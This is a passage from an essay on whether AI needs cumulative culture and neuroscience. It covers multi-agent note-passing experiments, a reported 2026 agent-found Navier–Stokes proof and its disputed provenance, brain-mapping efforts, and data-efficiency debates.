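Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left its successor a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules. The chains learned. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.2 points out of 5 with no information and 4.1 in the last four lives of a chain. As a single agent, though, it reached 4.6, and for most of the six models tested, a chain of eight agents ended up doing about as well as the single agent had after four lives.

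Liu then changed what the agents could read. The table gives average scores for GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its chains had lost the most.

| What the player received | What the writer of the note had read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A short note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
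| Its own memory of every life | No note | 4.24 |

Handing over to a new agent caused no loss if it could read the full record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. A correct fact survived into the next note 89 percent of the time, but a missing fact appeared there only 14 percent of the time. Liu suggests that some rules take several lives to work out, and that the clues get lost because no single writer knows they matter. The results from the ten worlds overstate the effect, but across all 56 worlds, a writer with the full record still recovered about 60 percent of the loss.

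Books and papers mostly record conclusions, so human writing probably leaves out observations whose importance the writer didn't see. An AI agent can get around this problem by giving its successor its whole record, as long as the record fits into the successor's input. People can't do this, so an apprentice never gets a complete memory of a master craftsman's forty years of work.

These experiments show language models improving over generations, which is cumulative culture in the looser sense, but they don't show a group of models producing something that no single model could have found.

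### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, a much larger group of agents made a discovery about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed the result.

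OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September, gave them a stored copy of the internet and divided them into groups. About 100 of them first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI hasn't said how well a single agent or a smaller group would have done, so we can't tell how much the size of the group contributed.

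The proof was new, but much of the work behind it had already been published. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the proof relied heavily on work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a breakdown by stacking infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow. In their version, the outside force became too irregular to meet the terms of the prize, and the remaining task was to keep it smooth.

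Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been extending the same approach with a lot of help from AI. By 22 August they had a checked but unpublished proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used the company's model to complete the work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. In its announcement, the company said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

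If OpenAI's account is right, the agents needed only published writing and their own work to take up a research programme that few people had mastered and complete its hardest step. That would be very strong evidence that text can convey a culture's most advanced knowledge, at least in mathematics. Farrell and colleagues could still call the model a cultural technology, because they expect such systems to find connections that nobody had noticed. But a technology that can complete such a step has at least one of the abilities they reserve for people.

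According to Buckmaster, the most recent part of the knowledge wasn't in any text and reached OpenAI through conversation, much as ideas pass between companies in Silicon Valley coffee shops. If so, the case would be weaker evidence about what a model can learn by reading. The agents would still have gone further than Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had no proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations at the time.

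Either way, the agents had an advantage that most fields lack, because Lean can check a finished proof as reliably as the rules of Go decide a game. OpenAI checked this one in 17 hours. Nobody can check an answer about how to run a school that quickly, so the same method is much less certain to work on such questions.

People also did some of the work of a collective brain. OpenAI's researchers had a program gather the best ideas from each group of agents, then passed them to other groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to a bumblebee's. They launched the effort partly because their new model was performing so much better than earlier ones, and partly because they had heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI later learned that the rumour came from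 Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the Euler equations, which aren't among the prize problems. The rumour had grown as it spread, the kind of copying error Henrich had in mind, and it was part of the reason OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a problem that nobody had yet solved.

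## What is known about the brain, and whether AI has needed it

OpenAI built the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem without first finding out how a mathematician's brain works. Allen and Greaves, in their complexity brake argument, expected brain science to matter far more. How wrong they were depends on how much neuroscientists know, how much of that knowledge AI researchers have used, and whether brains stay ahead in the abilities where they still lead.

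### Small circuits and large maps

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, a map of all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and their connections. They had traced the connections by hand over more than a decade. The map helped biologists find the neurons that make the worm back away from a touch on the head. Models based on it can now reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues).

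Forty years later, though, nobody has a simulation that does everything a worm does. The map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, and often not whether one excites or inhibits the other. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the rest responded. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons release chemicals that act on cells the neurons aren't connected to.

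The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters, whose rhythm Byrnes would replace with one line of code, is ten times smaller. Neuroscientists have known its wiring since the 1980s. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of it, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections. More than 400,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm, some with very different settings. So knowing the wiring and the rhythm isn't enough to tell how a particular animal produces that rhythm. This helps engineers, because many designs can do the same job.

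The next big advance was a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections (Rivera 2024, *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*). Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

Researchers have learned a good deal from the fly's wiring alone. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation in which every neuron had identical properties and the strength of a connection depended only on the number of contacts in the map. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active. Another team modelled part of the visual system and also trained the model on a visual task. It predicted the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduced the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments,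 according to Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*. But neither model includes learning or hunger, which changes how a fly reacts to sugar.

In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The researchers had first recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a cell responds to with what it connects to. They found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another. Yet the cube is only about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, and many of its connections lead outside it. The map also captures the connections at only one moment, so it can't show how they change when the mouse learns.

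Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent maps of young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, a map of the human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Recording what neurons do is further behind. No method has captured every electrical pulse from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring what a circuit does from its structure is an unsolved problem, and they don't know which biological details a faithful copy of a brain would need.

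### The virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The company joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converted events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updated the brain model, and converted the activity of a few output neurons into commands to walk, turn, groom or eat. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry such signals from brain to body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The simulated eyes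 hardly affected what the fly did.

The controllers help so much that it is hard to tell what the brain's wiring contributed. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed this by connecting the fly's body to a simulation of the worm's nervous system. They trained a network to translate between the two, and this "digital sphinx" also walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network might also have produced a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, grants that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". A fair test would compare the real wiring with a scrambled version and see which better predicts what living flies do.

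A newer map may make such tests easier. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a map, published in September 2026, of a male fly's brain and the nerve cord that links it to the body. Within days, people posted videos of simulated flies playing computer games. Mineault examined the simulations whose code he could find, and most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

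### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Many neuroscientists hope that more data will lead to an understanding of the brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this hope on a machine that engineers already understood completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every transistor, which is more than anyone can do with a brain.

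They began by removing one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Nearly half of the removals made no difference, and nearly half stopped all three games. The others stopped only one or two games. Each transistor does a small, general job that a particular game may or may not need, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also rose and fell with the brightness of the screen, although they had no special role in displaying it. Other analyses detected the clock signal that synchronizes the chip, but none of them revealed how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out.

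Brains may be easier to study than chips in some ways. The 6502's transistors serve whatever program is running, whereas many neurons have lasting functions of their own. Mineault's example is a ring of neurons in the fly that works as a compass, and whose physical layout helps to explain how. In other ways brains may be harder to study. An engineer can explain a chip by describing its modules and how they fit together, but Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has modules of that kind. Jonas and Kording showed that standard methods can mislead even with perfect data, so there is reason to doubt that bigger maps will be enough by themselves.

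### What AI borrowed

AI researchers have taken some ideas from neuroscience, beginning with the artificial neuron, a simplified version of a real one that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. The clearest later example is the convolutional network. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to an edge at a particular angle in one place, and others to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network whose layers alternately detect a pattern at every position and combine the results from neighbouring positions. Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained similar networks with backpropagation, and in 2012 a convolutional network won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that most of the field switched to neural networks.

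However, in 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough images, even though it has much less of the visual cortex's structure built in. Borrowing that structure for convolutional networks saved AI researchers years, but they might have managed without it.

Reinforcement learning is often cited as another debt, because its central formula closely matches the behaviour of neurons that release dopamine. But the formula came first. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' experiments with animals. The learner keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come, and corrects it using the error

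δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a light always comes on just before a drop of juice worth 1, and that γ is 1. At first the juice is a surprise, so it produces an error of 1. After training, V rises to 1 as soon as the light comes on. The error now occurs at the light, and the juice produces none, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1. Wolfram Schultz had found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in a burst at the surprise, do not respond to the expected juice, and pause when it is missing. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this pattern with the formula, which came from AI research that drew partly on psychology.

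| AI method | Early version in AI | Matching discovery in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1959 |
| Learning from errors in predicted reward | 1980s | 1997 |
| Learning the whole range of possible rewards | 2017 | 2020 |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | None that neuroscientists agree on |
| Transformers | 2017 | None that neuroscientists agree on |

Language models depend most on the last two. Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 to study rounding errors in computer programs. The brain almost certainly doesn't use it in this form, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, partly because the error signals would have to travel backwards through connections that mirror the forward ones. The transformer's inventors were working on translation, and chose a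 design that lets a chip process all the words of a text at once. They called its main operation "attention", but Byrnes, commenting on the essay, says that circuits in the cortex look nothing like a transformer's layers.

AI did need some neuroscience. The psychologist David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who popularized backpropagation in 1986, were working on networks of simple units largely because brains are built that way. But most of what AI took from the brain was this general idea, which was already available in 1943.

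Researchers still only partly understand the resulting models, even though they can read every parameter, record every unit and change any of them at will, the same access that Jonas and Kording had to the chip. A complete map therefore doesn't explain an artificial network, just as it doesn't explain a worm. Engineers have built these abilities without an explanation, but the lack of one makes it hard to predict where a system will fail.

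### Moravec's paradox

People who think AI still needs neuroscience can point to the things brains do better. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us even though they are extremely complex. Abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good at it to beat us.

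For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The models mostly misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted. Only 58 percent of the questions include an image, so the models got those questions wrong at least about twice as often as the rest.

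The order of difficulty is what Moravec would have predicted. People did best on visual questions, with 84 percent right, and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, with 76 percent. The models showed the reverse order, averaging 98 percent on the mathematical questions and 83 percent on the visual ones. People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Extra reasoning didn't help much on the visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on the mathematical questions but only three on the visual ones.

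Kelly and colleagues measured reliability by asking four similar versions of each question four times each, and counting a question as passed only if all 16 answers were right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 92.4 percent of the questions. It got 97.8 percent of individual answers right, so if its mistakes had been spread evenly, it would have passed only about 70 percent. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong, which suggests specific weaknesses rather than random errors.

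The exam is a better guide to where models are weak than to how weak they are. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a set of earlier models had failed it and, for the main version, at least three of four people had answered it correctly. Although both rules favoured people, individuals averaged only 90.8 percent, below the best models.

The best models still miss some simple things that people see, and choosing questions that are harder for models makes the gap look much wider. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three out of three people had answered correctly, and removed those that models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra, which was right 96.8 percent of the time on Humanity's First Exam, solved 65.6 percent of these within three tries, but only 27.5 percent of the counting questions.

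But models are improving quickly. On the visual part of Humanity's First Exam, the share of questions that Anthropic's models answered reliably rose from 30.5 percent with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4 percent with Fable 5.2. The share for OpenAI's models rose from 73.9 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. All four models came out within four months of each other. No company has said a discovery about the brain was responsible, although companies say little about how they train their models.

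An alternative to Moravec's explanation is that AI developers have the least data for the oldest skills, because people never had to write those skills down. Neural networks could name the objects in photographs years before they could hold a conversation, even though language evolved much more recently than vision. Moravec's explanation predicts the opposite order, and data and computing power explain the actual order better. However, neither exam tests movement, where both explanations predict that machines will have the most trouble.

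### Learning from few examples

By about age 12, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. Leading open models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, needed the equivalent of 13,300 years of play against itself to reach the top rank, while a person can become competitive in less than a year. Byrnes believes, partly for other reasons, that the brain uses a far better learning algorithm than any in AI. He guesses that with such an algorithm, human-level AI could train on a single gaming graphics card.

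*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about 17 years watching things move. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge matters by redrawing a simple video game so that its ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked familiar. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the redrawn one. Most of these changes made little difference to a learning program, which had started without that knowledge.

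The essay also estimates that by the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest collections of training text contain. Byrnes makes the good point that people who are born blind, or even both deaf and blind, receive only a small fraction of that information but are about as intelligent as everyone else.

Another of the essay's explanations is size. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have parameters, and larger networks need less data to reach the same level. But the formula behind this claim implies that size can explain very little of the gap. In the version that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024, the error of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is

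L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

A model with 10 trillion parameters might be trained on 40 trillion tokens of text. According to the formula, a model with 150 trillion parameters would reach the same error with about 16 trillion tokens, and even an infinitely large one would need 10 trillion. Children hear tens of thousands of times fewer words than that. The formula comes from experiments on much smaller networks, so it may not hold at this scale, but it doesn't support the idea that a bigger model would learn from as few words as a child does.

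The essay's best evidence comes from programs that practise in simulations they have learned. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns to predict what will happen after each move in a game and uses the predictions to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was higher than human testers', and it beat them on 15 of the games. It did very badly on games that require long exploration before any reward, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points and a person scored 70,000.

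This came from steady progress. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) found that the amount of play needed to reach a given Atari score had been halving every 10 to 18 months. In 2023 the program in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, passed the human average on the two-hour test without planning ahead, largely because it used bigger networks. Neither program depended on a new discovery about the brain.

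Byrnes is not persuaded. He thinks that if a program needs millions of imagined games, those games should count when we compare it with a person. He also proposes a fairer test than the usual one, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours of driving. He says no existing program could learn to drive that way, because otherwise somebody would have done it instead of collecting hundreds of millions of miles of data. The essay gives a chance of about 60 percent that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is far more than 30 hours, and nobody has tried it.

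So the essay shows that many of the most dramatic comparisons are unfair, but it doesn't show that the gap would disappear in a fair comparison. The gap may also matter less than it seems to. A company has to train a model only once and can then run thousands of copies, so a model that learns slowly can still be cheap to use.

### Learning on the job

People also keep learning after their training ends. A new employee is usually much more useful after a year, whereas a language model soon loses what it works out on the job. Training the model on each day's work could fix that but is risky, because training a network only on new material tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989.

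Learning new things without forgetting old ones is one of the problems where neuroscience might help AI most. The brain seems to store new events quickly in the hippocampus and replay them later, often during sleep, so that the cortex can gradually absorb them alongside older memories. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind borrowed a related idea, that the brain protects the connections that matter most for what it has already learned, and used it to train one network on several Atari games in turn. The network forgot much less than an ordinary one, but developers of language models have not made the method a standard part of training. They can get much of the same benefit by mixing old examples in with the new ones, which doesn't require knowing how the hippocampus works.

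*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that a full solution will combine a way to move what a model has just read into its parameters with a learned model of the world in which it can practise. Both already exist in limited forms, and both would use a lot of extra computation for each new experience. EfficientZero V2 and similar programs need to model only one small game at a time, but nobody has yet built a world model broad enough for the range of work that language models do. If larger versions of these methods keep failing, the case for going back to the brain for ideas will become much stronger.
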